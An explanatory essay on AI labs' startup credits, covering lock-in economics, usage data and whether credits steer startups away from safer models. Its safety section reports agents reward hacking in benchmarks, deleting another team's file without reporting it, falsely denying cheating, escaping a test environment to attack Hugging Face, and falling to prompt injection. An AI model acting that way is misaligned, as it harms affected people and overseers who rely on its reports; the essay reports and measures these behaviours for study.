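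Suppose that any seller would spend *c* = $60,000 a year to serve a particular startup, that all the sellers' models are equally good, and that the startup would spend *k* = $30,000 to change from one to another. The startup needs one more year of service. If it leaves, it pays the rival's price plus the cost of changing. When the rival sells at cost, that comes to:

*c* + *k* = $60,000 + $30,000 = $90,000

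The rival can win the startup only if the current seller charges more than $90,000. At $89,000, the startup would pay nearly 50% more than the service costs and would still do better to stay.

The seller has less room to raise its price if the startup expects to need the service for longer, because the startup can spread the cost of changing over more years. If a rival promises to keep its yearly price, *c*, at $60,000 for *n* years, and changing costs *k*, the startup should leave once its current seller's yearly price goes above *c* + *k* ÷ *n*.

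| Years of service still needed | Highest yearly price that keeps the startup | Seller's total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | $66,000 | $30,000 |

The seller's total margin is the same in every row. Moving would cost the startup $30,000, so that is the most the seller can earn from its reluctance to move, however long the startup stays.

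A seller that foresees a $30,000 margin in the second year can afford to lose up to $30,000 in the first to win the customer. Competition for new customers therefore pushes the first-year price down towards *c* − *k*, or $30,000. At that price, the startup pays $30,000 in the first year and $90,000 in the second, and the $120,000 total equals the cost of providing two years of service. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs".

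A startup credit works like the bargain, since it gives new customers a low price without changing the list price for everyone else. When the credit runs out, the startup pays the full list price, so its bill goes up without any change to the price list. Newcomers without credits and customers who could easily leave also pay the list price, so a seller can't raise it for locked-in startups without losing some of those customers.

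By the same reasoning, a seller can use lock-in to recover a subsidy only up to the startup's switching cost. A free first year would cost the seller $60,000, twice what it could recover from a startup with a $30,000 switching cost. The email startup could change models for about $8,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer some startups $500,000 in credits. The cost of changing models can't justify credits that large, which is another sign that the labs are betting on a few startups growing fast. Lock-in explains cloud credits better, because moving a whole product to another cloud costs far more than changing models.

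Sellers also have a reason to make leaving harder, since a larger *k* allows a larger margin. Farrell and Klemperer argue that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility can be more profitable even when it is inefficient. Dominant firms gain the most from incompatibility.

### When the pattern fails

Lock-in gives a seller little power over a startup that already uses several suppliers, a practice economists call multi-homing. If a startup spends $5,000 a year keeping a second model tested and ready, it can move its requests as soon as the first seller's price rises above the second's, without first paying $30,000 to switch. The CMA found that few small and medium-sized customers use several clouds, but a startup can use several models on one cloud. One provider told the CMA that it was adding other labs' models because of "strong customer demand" for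 using more than one.

Falling prices also weaken lock-in. If a rival finds a cheaper way to run its model and cuts its price from $60,000 to $25,000, the startup could switch for a first-year total of $55,000, including the cost of switching. To keep the startup, its current seller would have to charge $55,000 or less, which is below the seller's own cost of $60,000. The startup's price then falls despite the lock-in, but by less than it would if switching were free.

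A better model can justify switching just as a lower price can. Suppose a rival's model costs the same but makes fewer mistakes, which saves the startup $40,000 a year in staff time. If changing models costs $30,000, the startup would recover that within the first year, so it should switch. Lock-in is weaker still when a lab retires a model, because the startup has to adapt to a new one anyway. If adapting to the current lab's next model would cost $20,000 and moving to a rival's would cost $30,000, leaving costs only $10,000 more than staying. Verint faced this choice when it replaced a Claude model with models from Alibaba and Amazon.

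Competition can also lead sellers to give startups the later margin in advance, as in the two-year example, but startups don't all benefit equally. Suppose only half of them survive to the second year. Each seller then expects a later margin of $15,000 per startup, so it charges $45,000 in the first year instead of $30,000. A startup that fails has paid $45,000 for a service that cost $60,000. One that survives pays $45,000 and then $90,000, or $135,000 for a service that cost $120,000, and the extra $15,000 covers the loss on a startup that failed. Many founders might accept that bargain, since they have little cash at the start and should have more if they succeed.

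The two-year example also exaggerates the ripoff, because the seller has no reason to keep prices down in the final year. Real sellers keep recruiting new customers while they serve old ones. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* (2016) examines competition without a final year and the conditions in which switching costs increase it. AI labs face a similar tradeoff because they sell to new and old customers from the same price list. If they raise prices to profit from startups that can't easily leave, they make it harder to attract new ones.

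## What startups do when the credits run out

Some startups drop a cloud when its credits end, some move to a rival that offers new ones, and most that survive seem to settle on one or two providers. The most direct evidence comes from interviews that the research firm Jigsaw did for the CMA in 2024, which focused on clouds and covered AI models only briefly. Economists have since measured which models companies use, but their data don't show which companies had credits. The evidence is therefore clear that startups respond to credits, but not on how often credits change which model a startup ends up using.

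### What startups told the UK authority

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024) is based on interviews of up to an hour that Jigsaw held with 60 people from 50 companies between January and March 2024. All 60 helped to choose their company's cloud. The CMA paid for the work and picked the companies at random from customer lists supplied by AWS, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle.

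The sample is better suited to studying established customers than startups. The AWS, Microsoft and Google lists included only companies that had spent at least $100,000 in 2022, which probably excluded most startups relying on credits. The sample also left out startups that had already failed. Jigsaw warned that people were recalling past decisions, sometimes imprecisely, and that its findings could not be turned into percentages, so it wrote "some" or "a few" instead.

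Jigsaw described credits as "a major influence on choice" for startups, along with the technical chief's past experience and advice from investors and early staff. Startups often used several clouds in their first years to collect credits from each, which kept their costs low and let them experiment. They moved to one or two providers as their product, funding and customers became more settled.

One company, which sells business forecasts made with AI, got startup credits from all five providers. It used Microsoft's first, then AWS's, and saved Google's for last because it wanted to end up with Google. It used little of the credits from IBM and Oracle and closed those accounts. Its co-founder thought Google gave better advice and had a much faster data analysis tool. AWS and Microsoft later offered the company more credits to switch, but he preferred to have his engineers work on the product.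 The company seems to have used the clouds in an order set by its credits and stayed with Google because it preferred Google.

Two other companies switched providers mainly for the credits. One had been with IBM for six months when Google offered it $300,000 in credits over two years if it moved everything. Google had approached it only six months before the interview, so the company had not yet had to decide whether to stay as a paying customer. The other had been with AWS for two years when it moved to Google for £300,000 in credits, also over two years. It struggled to adapt some of its AI services to Google's systems but finished the move.

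A new credit from another cloud provider can undo the lock-in that an earlier credit helped create. Suppose a startup would use $5,000 of the new credit each month for two years, or $120,000 in total, and moving would take two engineers a month, at a cost of about $32,000. The startup would save about $88,000 by moving, even if it thought the two clouds were equally good.

Jigsaw also found a few companies using five or more clouds. Some were startups that used certain providers only because they were free or heavily discounted, and did not plan to keep them once the credits ended. In its provisional report, the CMA summarised this as some startups planning to leave their "current cloud provider". This overstates the finding, because Jigsaw was describing extra providers that these companies kept separate from their main cloud.

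Civo, a small cloud provider, told the CMA that startups rarely come back to small providers after using up a large provider's credits, because leaving is slow and expensive. Civo competes with the providers that offer those credits, so it has an interest in the question. But its account and Jigsaw's could both be true, since a startup could easily drop a cloud it uses for one experiment and still be stuck with the one that runs its product.

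Credits can also sway large companies. A global financial services company that already used two clouds told Jigsaw it decided where to put newly moved systems largely by which provider offered more credits, apparently because it saw little other difference between them. Startups may choose models the same way. One that finds two models equally good at answering emails has little reason to turn down the free one, but one that needs the best coding model might pay for it.

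### How companies divide their use among models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies which AI models companies use. It combines public figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, with Microsoft's records of business customers on Azure. One of the four authors also works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft, and both companies sell models.

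OpenRouter is the more useful source on startups, because its customers are mostly app developers and tend to be young companies. But it is a small part of the market. It handled about 100 trillion tokens in 2025 up to early December, roughly as many as Azure's model service did in three months. Nearly half of its recent traffic was for programming.

Most OpenRouter customers appear to be spending cash. They either buy a balance in advance and pay a 5.5% fee, or connect an existing account with a lab and pay a 5% fee. A startup could spend a lab's token credits through a connected account, but one using AWS credits on Bedrock would have little reason to use OpenRouter. OpenRouter's data therefore probably exclude much of the use that credits pay for.

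In the Azure records, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others.

For the email startup, that pattern would mean sending at least 270,000 of its 300,000 monthly requests to one model and using the rest to try others, so that it learned something about them without depending on them. But the Azure figures can't show whether startups keep models from several labs as backups, because nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A company that used GPT-4o and GPT-4 counted as using two models.

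*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found much more mixing of models. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent large amounts of work to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But these tools have many users with different preferences, so the mix doesn't show that any one customer relied on several models.

The most popular models change quickly. In December 2025 the ten most used models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, before their release. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. A 2026 version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, also reports frequent changes among the leading models.

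These totals can't show how many customers stay with a model. If a model handles a billion tokens a day in both March and June, it may have kept all its customers or lost half and replaced them. To measure retention, a researcher would need to follow the same companies over time.

### What happens when a new or free model appears

Popular new models rarely seem to take work away from other labs' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash earlier that month, and Demirer and colleagues saw little sign that it replaced any existing model. It seemed to bring in new use instead. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, also reports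 that new models rarely win users from other labs, citing Claude Opus 4.5, which drew few from Gemini.

This fits with the rapid changes at the top because OpenRouter was growing so fast that a lab could take the lead by winning new work while its rivals kept the work they had. If most companies behave this way, credits would be most likely to affect a startup's choice of model when it builds its first product or starts a new project.

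The launch of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 is the closest thing to a test of free use. xAI subsidised the model heavily and made deals with coding tools, and Roo Code users could use it for free. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic, but use of the other leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, continued on its earlier trend.

A free model can reduce its rivals' market share without reducing their usage. Suppose customers send 100 million tokens a day through a service, 40 million of them to Claude. If a free model then brings in another 50 million, Claude's share falls from 40% to 27%, even though its customers use it as much as before.

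The Grok case suggests that people use a free model partly for work they would not have paid for. Similarly, a startup with credits might run far more tests without moving its product to the covered model. But the comparison covers only one launch and about 20 days on either side of it, too short a time for many companies to change a finished product. The model was also fast and cheap without the subsidy. Demirer and colleagues do not report how many users stayed once they had to pay.

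They also estimated how use responds to price by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model on the same day. When one seller's price was 1% lower, customers used about 1.1% more of its tokens. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's own software, which factors in price when a customer lets it choose the seller.

That estimate can't be used to predict the effect of a credit. It describes a choice between sellers of one model, while a startup with a credit may be choosing between different models. It also describes small price changes, while a credit cuts the price to zero. If use kept rising 1.1% for every 1% cut in price, halving the price would increase use about 2.1 times, and use would grow without limit as the price approached zero, which is impossible.

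Demand for closed models such as Claude is even harder to estimate, because their list prices rarely change. Weighted by use, their prices changed in only 0.9% of the weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, faced the same problem and could estimate demand only by grouping models together.

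Two startups may pay very different amounts for the same model in the same week because only one has a credit. Researchers could therefore learn more about the effect of price by matching records of who received credits to what those startups used than by studying years of published price lists.

### What spending surveys add

Surveys of large companies suggest that few change labs in any one year. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a company they already used. The 11% figure is far higher than the share of customers who change cloud provider, which the CMA put below 1% a year, although the two figures cover different customers and years.

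The paper also gives each lab's share of what large companies spend on models.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | Not given | 27% |
| Google | 7% | Not given | 21% |

These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and gains if other companies see Anthropic as the market leader. The figures may still be right, but they need checking against a source without a stake in any lab. They also describe large companies, which mostly buy under contract and don't qualify for startup credits.

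Anthropic's share could have risen even if few companies switched labs, because total spending was growing and large companies often add a second lab without dropping the first. The figures therefore can't show whether customers who started with OpenAI left it.

Tokens give a different picture from spending. Since February 2026, models from Chinese developers have handled at least 30% of business tokens on OpenRouter every week, with a peak of 46%, according to Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token Usage*, which draws on an investigation by CNBC. These models cost 60–90% less than American ones. If a group of models handled 40% of the tokens at a price 80% lower than the rest, it would receive only about 12% of the money:

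(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.12

OpenRouter customers mostly pay for themselves, so their interest in cheap models may indicate what startups would choose without credits. But OpenRouter makes prices easy to compare, so it probably attracts customers who care more than most about cost. Some of them may also use credits to run more expensive models elsewhere.

### Why market share can't show what credits did

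Suppose a survey found that most startups with Anthropic credits used Claude as their main model, and that few startups without them did. This would not show that the credits led startups to choose Claude, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

For example, suppose that 60% of startups backed by venture capital would choose model A without any credit, because many of them build coding tools and A is good at coding. Only 40% of other startups would choose it. The lab then gives credits to the startups with venture capital, and their share rises to 70%. The survey would show a gap of 30 percentage points, but the credits caused only 10 of them:

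observed gap = effect of the credits + gap that would have existed anyway

30 points = 10 points + 20 points

Researchers see only the total, and there are several reasons to expect the second part to be large. Startups usually need an investor to get the biggest credits, and investors choose companies partly by what they build. Investors also advise startups on technology, according to the people Jigsaw interviewed. A startup may therefore get credits for a model and a recommendation to use it from the same person.

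A survey could make credits look more effective than they were, because a lab with a popular model can raise more money and so give more credits away. Anthropic, for example, had already taken a lead among businesses with its coding tools when it raised its offer to Y Combinator companies in 2026. But if a lab raised its credits because its model was losing customers, a survey would make the credits look less effective than they were.

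Sometimes the choice of model comes before the credit. Google's largest startup offer is for companies that already build their product on Gemini or plan to, and many of them would probably use Gemini without the credit. Microsoft gives bigger credits to startups that use Azure more, so heavy use of Azure is partly a cause of the credit as well as a result.

Watching what startups do after their credits end doesn't solve the problem either. If a startup's one-year credit ended in December 2025, none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter at that point had existed when the credit began, so the startup might have changed models with or without a credit. It might also have raised money or hired its first machine learning engineer that year. A startup that kept its model might have been locked in or have thought the model was still the best.

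### A test that could settle it

A credit program with a cut-off score allows a fairer comparison. Suppose a provider scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and gives $100,000 in credits to those that score at least 70. A startup that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, apart from the credits. If startups just above the cut-off use the model the credits cover far more often than those just below it, the credits are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

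The researcher would record each startup's main model before the award, while the credit lasted, and at least six months after it ended. The last measurement matters most because a model could be popular for a year while it was free and then lose nearly all its users.

| Share using the covered model as their main one | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
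| Before the award | 35% | 35% | None |
| While the credit lasts | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Six months after it ends | 38% | 50% | 12 points |

The equal shares in the first row would suggest that the two groups were alike. The second row would show that the credit changed which model startups used, and the third that about half of this effect lasted after they had to pay. If the difference in the third row were close to zero, the credit would have acted as a long free trial. If it were still 25 points, startups would have kept the model they were given, but the researcher would still have to find out whether they liked it or found it too hard to replace.

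The test would need a fairly large program. For an 80% chance of detecting a 25-percentage-point difference, a simple comparison needs about 60 startups on each side of the cut-off. It needs about 265 on each side for a 12-point difference and about 1,500 for a 5-point difference. A real study would need more, because it has to adjust for the possibility that startups with higher scores prefer different models anyway. A Y Combinator batch of 200 companies would be too small, but AWS's far larger Activate program might have enough applicants near a cut-off.

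The cut-off also has to be one that startups can't aim for. Google's main offer is limited to companies under five years old, so well-organised founders can apply just before the fifth birthday while less organised ones may miss it, and the two groups would then differ in more than their credits. Microsoft's steps are worse because a startup can deliberately raise its Azure use to reach the next one. A score that applicants never see would be much harder to manipulate.

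If startups above the line also get technical help or introductions to investors, the researcher can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the credit. Startups below the line may get credits elsewhere, which would make the effect of the credit being studied look smaller than it was.

Data on what startups do when their credits run out would have to come from the startups themselves, because each provider sees only its own sales. AWS knows how much Claude a startup uses on Bedrock, but not what the startup buys directly from OpenAI. A researcher could ask each startup for its invoices and the name of its main model. The study would have to include startups that closed, because credits might keep some startups in business that would otherwise have failed, and those startups could have unusual preferences.

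A lottery would be simpler than a cut-off. If a provider had more good applicants than credits and chose among them at random, the winners and losers would differ only by chance. Anthropic could have done this in October 2026, when it closed its program and turned away startups whose applications it was still reviewing. Comparing those startups with the last ones it accepted would be a rough substitute, but the open program's $1,000 in API credits, which would have covered about two days of the email startup's bill for Claude Fable 5.2, was probably too little to change many choices.

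Another possible comparison is between Y Combinator batches, because Anthropic raised their credits from $30,000 to $500,000 in 2026. But OpenAI changed its own offer within weeks, and later batches could choose from newer models, so a difference between batches could come from either lab's credits or from the models.

Neither Jigsaw nor Demirer and colleagues compared startups on either side of a credit cut-off. Demirer and colleagues wrote that the ideal way to measure how customers move between models would be to give randomly chosen customers access, but they had no such experiment.

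## Whether credits push startups away from safer models

A credit pushes a startup away from a safer model only if it covers a less safe one and the startup would otherwise have paid for the safer one. Models differ a lot in how they behave, and some credit rules could push startups toward less safe ones. But companies that build AI products say they choose models mostly for accuracy and cost. Nobody has measured whether credits have changed how many startups use safer models.

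A startup makes a safety-based choice when it picks a model because that model is less likely to cause harm. It may want a model that misbehaves less, such as one that won't mark a shopper's complaint as settled without dealing with it, or one that is harder for criminals to misuse. It may also prefer to buy from a lab with stronger safeguards, such as stricter testing before release. A startup that picks a model for its accuracy may end up with a safe one, but it has not chosen on safety and might switch to a free model that is just as accurate.

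### How much models differ

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its safety tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores its work or doing something it has no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

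The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

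Small gaps in this table may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Gray Swan's margin of error for that score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A margin of that size could not explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

Models from the same lab can differ far more in how often they cheat than the leading models of rival labs do. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, a gap of 55 percentage points, while Neon and OpenAI's Astra were 7 points apart. A startup that picks a lab for its reputation and then uses its cheapest model may get much worse behaviour than it expects.

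Whitehead (2026) wrote in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst. As a group they did cheat often, but the two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed.

Cheating is also only one measure, and models rank differently on others. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI agent will read, such as an email telling it to issue a refund. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting these attacks, according to Faisal, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The imaginary email startup should probably worry more about prompt injection than about cheating, because anyone can send its model a message.

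OpenAI did better than Google on Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. FAR.AI, another testing organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

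These safeguards mostly protect people other than the startup and its customers, so a startup has less reason to pay for them than for a model that does its work honestly.

### Testing the labs' claims

Anthropic has made safety central to its public image, and OpenAI's models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but neither fact is enough to show which lab's models are safer. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published cheating rates for five models from the two labs, and Anthropic's models cheated less. The institute had asked each model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. It counted a run as cheating if the model went beyond the task or broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system that was not the target. The results appear in the Chinese-language article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

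| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |

The institute ran GPT-5.4 through 475 tests. If it ran the others through as many, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the first and last models probably isn't. Gray Swan tested newer models on different tasks, so its results don't contradict the institute's. Together, the results show that a founder can't assume one lab's models always behave better.

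Asking a model whether it cheated is also an unreliable way to find out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit it. The institute cautioned that a false denial doesn't mean a model intends to deceive anyone as a person might. Either way, a buyer can't rely on the model's own account of its work instead of checking it.

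Both labs have also had failures that a benchmark score would not show. In July, OpenAI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In August, a UK evaluation found that agents running on both labs' models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

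A startup's own instructions can matter as much as its choice of model. In a study reported in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked each of the 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when they had no warning against cheating. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions included a detailed list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, though four models cheated more after a warning. An email startup that writes careful instructions and tests them might therefore get better behaviour from an average model than a careless rival gets from a good one.

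Where a startup buys a model could matter too. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any added safety filter. A startup that uses its cloud credits to buy a closed model on a cloud platform may get different filters from those tested. A startup that runs an open-weight model on rented machines has to add its own filters.

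### When a credit crowds out the safer model

Suppose 100 startups each choose between two equally accurate models that each cost $120,000 a year at list price. One model is safer, and the extra amounts the startups would pay for it are spread evenly from $0 to $200,000 a year. Without credits, all 100 choose the safer model, because it costs no more.

Now suppose each startup receives a credit that covers the whole cost of the other model but can't be spent on the safer one, which costs $120,000 in cash. A startup still chooses the safer model only if it values the difference at more than $120,000. The 60 startups that value it at less take the free model.

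Economists call this crowding out, because a subsidy leads buyers to drop something they would have chosen at normal prices. The model the 60 startups give up is worth an average of $60,000 a year more to each of them than the subsidized one, or $3.6 million a year in total, even though both have the same list price. If the credit had covered both models, the startups would have saved the same amount of cash and kept the safer one.

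In general, the number of startups that choose the other model is:

100 × (cash price of the safer model − cash price of the other model) ÷ $200,000

If the safer model costs less in cash, the number is zero. The table applies the formula to four kinds of credit, first with the two models at the same list price and then with the other model at half price.

| What the credit covers | Startups choosing the other model if it lists at $120,000 | Startups choosing it if it lists at $60,000 |
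|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no credit) | 0 | 30 |
| Only the other model | 60 | 60 |
| Both models | 0 | 0 |
| Only the safer model | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how credits can lead startups to choose the safer model. When the other model is cheaper, 30 startups choose it to save money. A credit that covers both models removes the difference in price, so those 30 choose the safer one. A credit that covers only the safer model has the same effect.

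These figures assume that each startup has enough spare credit to cover a model's full cost. If a startup's other bills left it with only $50,000 of spare credit, the other model would cost it $70,000 in cash instead of $120,000. At equal list prices, 25 startups would then switch to it instead of 60.

Google's rules come closest to making credits work against safety. A startup that wanted an agent that rarely cheats could use its main Google credit on Gemini 4 Neon but would have to pay cash for Claude Fable 5.2. But the two differ by only about 4 points in Gray Swan's test, and Google's credits also let the startup use Neon instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at no extra cost, which is a far bigger improvement. A startup that cared most about prompt injection might have preferred Gemini anyway.

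Microsoft's startup credits pay for OpenAI's models but not for Claude. Gray Swan's cheating rates suggest that this steers startups towards slightly better-behaved models, while the UK institute's rates suggest the opposite. AWS credits pay for Claude and apparently for OpenAI's models too, so they best match the table row for credits that cover both.

### What buyers look for

The amounts in the example are invented, and the number of startups a credit diverts depends on those amounts. The closest evidence is an April 2025 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, which asked executives at software companies that build AI products to rank what mattered most when they chose a model for a product. *The Builder's Playbook* (ICONIQ, 2025) reports the share of the 265 respondents who put each factor in their top three.

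| Factor | Share ranking it in the top three |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% |
| Cost | 57% |
| Ability to customise the model | 41% |
| Privacy | 34% |
| Speed of response | 25% |
| Transparency or explainability | 19% |
| Computing requirements | 18% |
| Security certification and service guarantees | 14% |
| Open source | 9% |
| Lock-in and ease of moving | 6% |

ICONIQ did not offer safety as an option, so the survey can't show that buyers ignore it. Some executives may have counted invented facts under accuracy and leaks of customer data under privacy. But the survey provides no evidence that many companies compare models by how often they cheat or how well they resist misuse. If safety had been a common reason for choosing a model, ICONIQ would probably have listed it.

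Only 6% put lock-in in their top three, although it affects what a startup can do when its credits end.

Cost had ranked last in ICONIQ's survey a year earlier. The firm suggested that cost moved up the ranking because models had become more alike and cheaper ones, such as DeepSeek's, had appeared. By January 2026, reliability and accuracy still ranked first and cost second, according to ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026). Credits might work partly because they lower cost, the factor that buyers rank second.

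The same executives did report safety-related problems once they used a model. When ICONIQ asked in 2025 about the main difficulties of putting models into products, 39% named hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 38% named explainability and trust, 26% named security, and one in five named regulation and ethics.

These surveys cover companies with yearly revenue from about $1 million to more than $1 billion, so many respondents are not startups that rely on credits. A young company with little cash might care even more about cost. A better test would ask founders to choose between pairs of models that differ in price, accuracy and cheating rate. If half of them chose the model that cheats less when it cost $60,000 more, researchers would know that the typical founder values the difference at about that much.

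### If few startups choose on safety

The survey results suggest a serious objection to the concern that credits push startups away from safer models. If startups don't choose models for their safety, credits can't displace choices made on that basis.

Suppose that only 20 of the 100 startups care about safety, and the amounts they would pay for it are still spread evenly from $0 to $200,000. The other 80 see no difference between the models, so without credits half of them pick each one. The safer model then has 60 users, the 20 that care and 40 that don't. If a credit covers only the other model, all 80 take it, and so do 12 of the 20 that care, which leaves the safer model with eight users.

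The objection is therefore right that credits would override few real preferences for safety, 12 in this case. But 52 fewer products would still run on the safer model, and it makes no difference to a shopper who gets a bad answer whether the startup's founder had thought about safety. Credits have the most influence over founders who see little difference between models.

Startups may also have more reason to care about safety than their survey answers suggest, because a startup can be liable for what its product does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada, not the company that made its chatbot's software, to compensate a passenger after the chatbot gave him wrong advice about claiming a discounted fare.

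But liability may not be enough to make a safer model worth its price. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost the email startup $59,400 a year more than Claude Opus 5, which cheated 10 percentage points more often in Gray Swan's tests. Suppose the startup's model deals with 120,000 complaints a year, and one in 100 gives it an opportunity to cheat. Using Fable would then prevent about 120 cases of cheating a year:

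120,000 × 1% × 10% = 120

Fable would be worth the extra cost only if avoiding each case saved the startup at least $495. That is unlikely for a dispute over a lost parcel, but quite possible for a startup that handles insurance claims or medical bookings. If a credit covered both models, the email startup would have no reason to take even a small risk to save money.

A startup's customers can also demand or refuse a particular model. If a bank offered a startup a $300,000 contract on condition that it used a bank-approved model, a $120,000 credit would not be worth losing the contract. Large companies do set conditions like this, but not always about how a model behaves. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte (2026), 77% of companies said that where AI is developed was a key factor when they chose new technology. That might rule out a Chinese model whatever its safety record. Only 21%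 said they had a mature system for governing AI agents, so most may not yet know what to ask of a supplier.

Founders may also give safety little weight because until recently they couldn't easily compare models on it. Most public data on AI model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. A founder who chose a model before December 2026 could not have used Gray Swan's tracker or Artificial Analysis's index. In the original example, all 100 startups would take the free model if they couldn't tell which one was safer, while 40 would pay for the safer model if they had good information.

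Few companies test their own products well enough to make up for this. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (July 2026) found that 67% of companies relied on user feedback to find quality problems, and 21% tested their products by attacking them. Only 44% had any way to detect prompt injections. But companies were adding staff for AI safety and reliability faster than for most other jobs, so buyers may be starting to take these problems more seriously.

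Better information also has to be trustworthy, and the organisations that test models often have ties to the companies that make them. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. It still published a poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron, which is some evidence of independence. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks for businesses that it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make models.

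*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the evaluators' own standard for independence has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for a lab or have a job offer from one. It also can't remove an evaluator's fear that a lab will refuse access to its next model after a harsh review. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations came with no conditions, and Transluce has done no paid evaluations. Such ties are a good reason for a startup to compare several evaluators' results before it pays more for a model, though they don't show that any particular score is wrong.

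### What happens when the credits end

No study has followed startups past the end of their credits, but the example can show what the outcome depends on.

The 60 startups that chose the other model because it was free will eventually run out of credits. Both models will then cost $120,000 again, and each startup would gain by moving to the safer one. The next table assumes that a startup moves if its gain over the next year is larger than the cost of changing.

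| Cost of changing models | Startups that move to the safer model | Startups that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| $8,000 | 56 | 4 |
| $30,000 | 45 | 15 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 50 |

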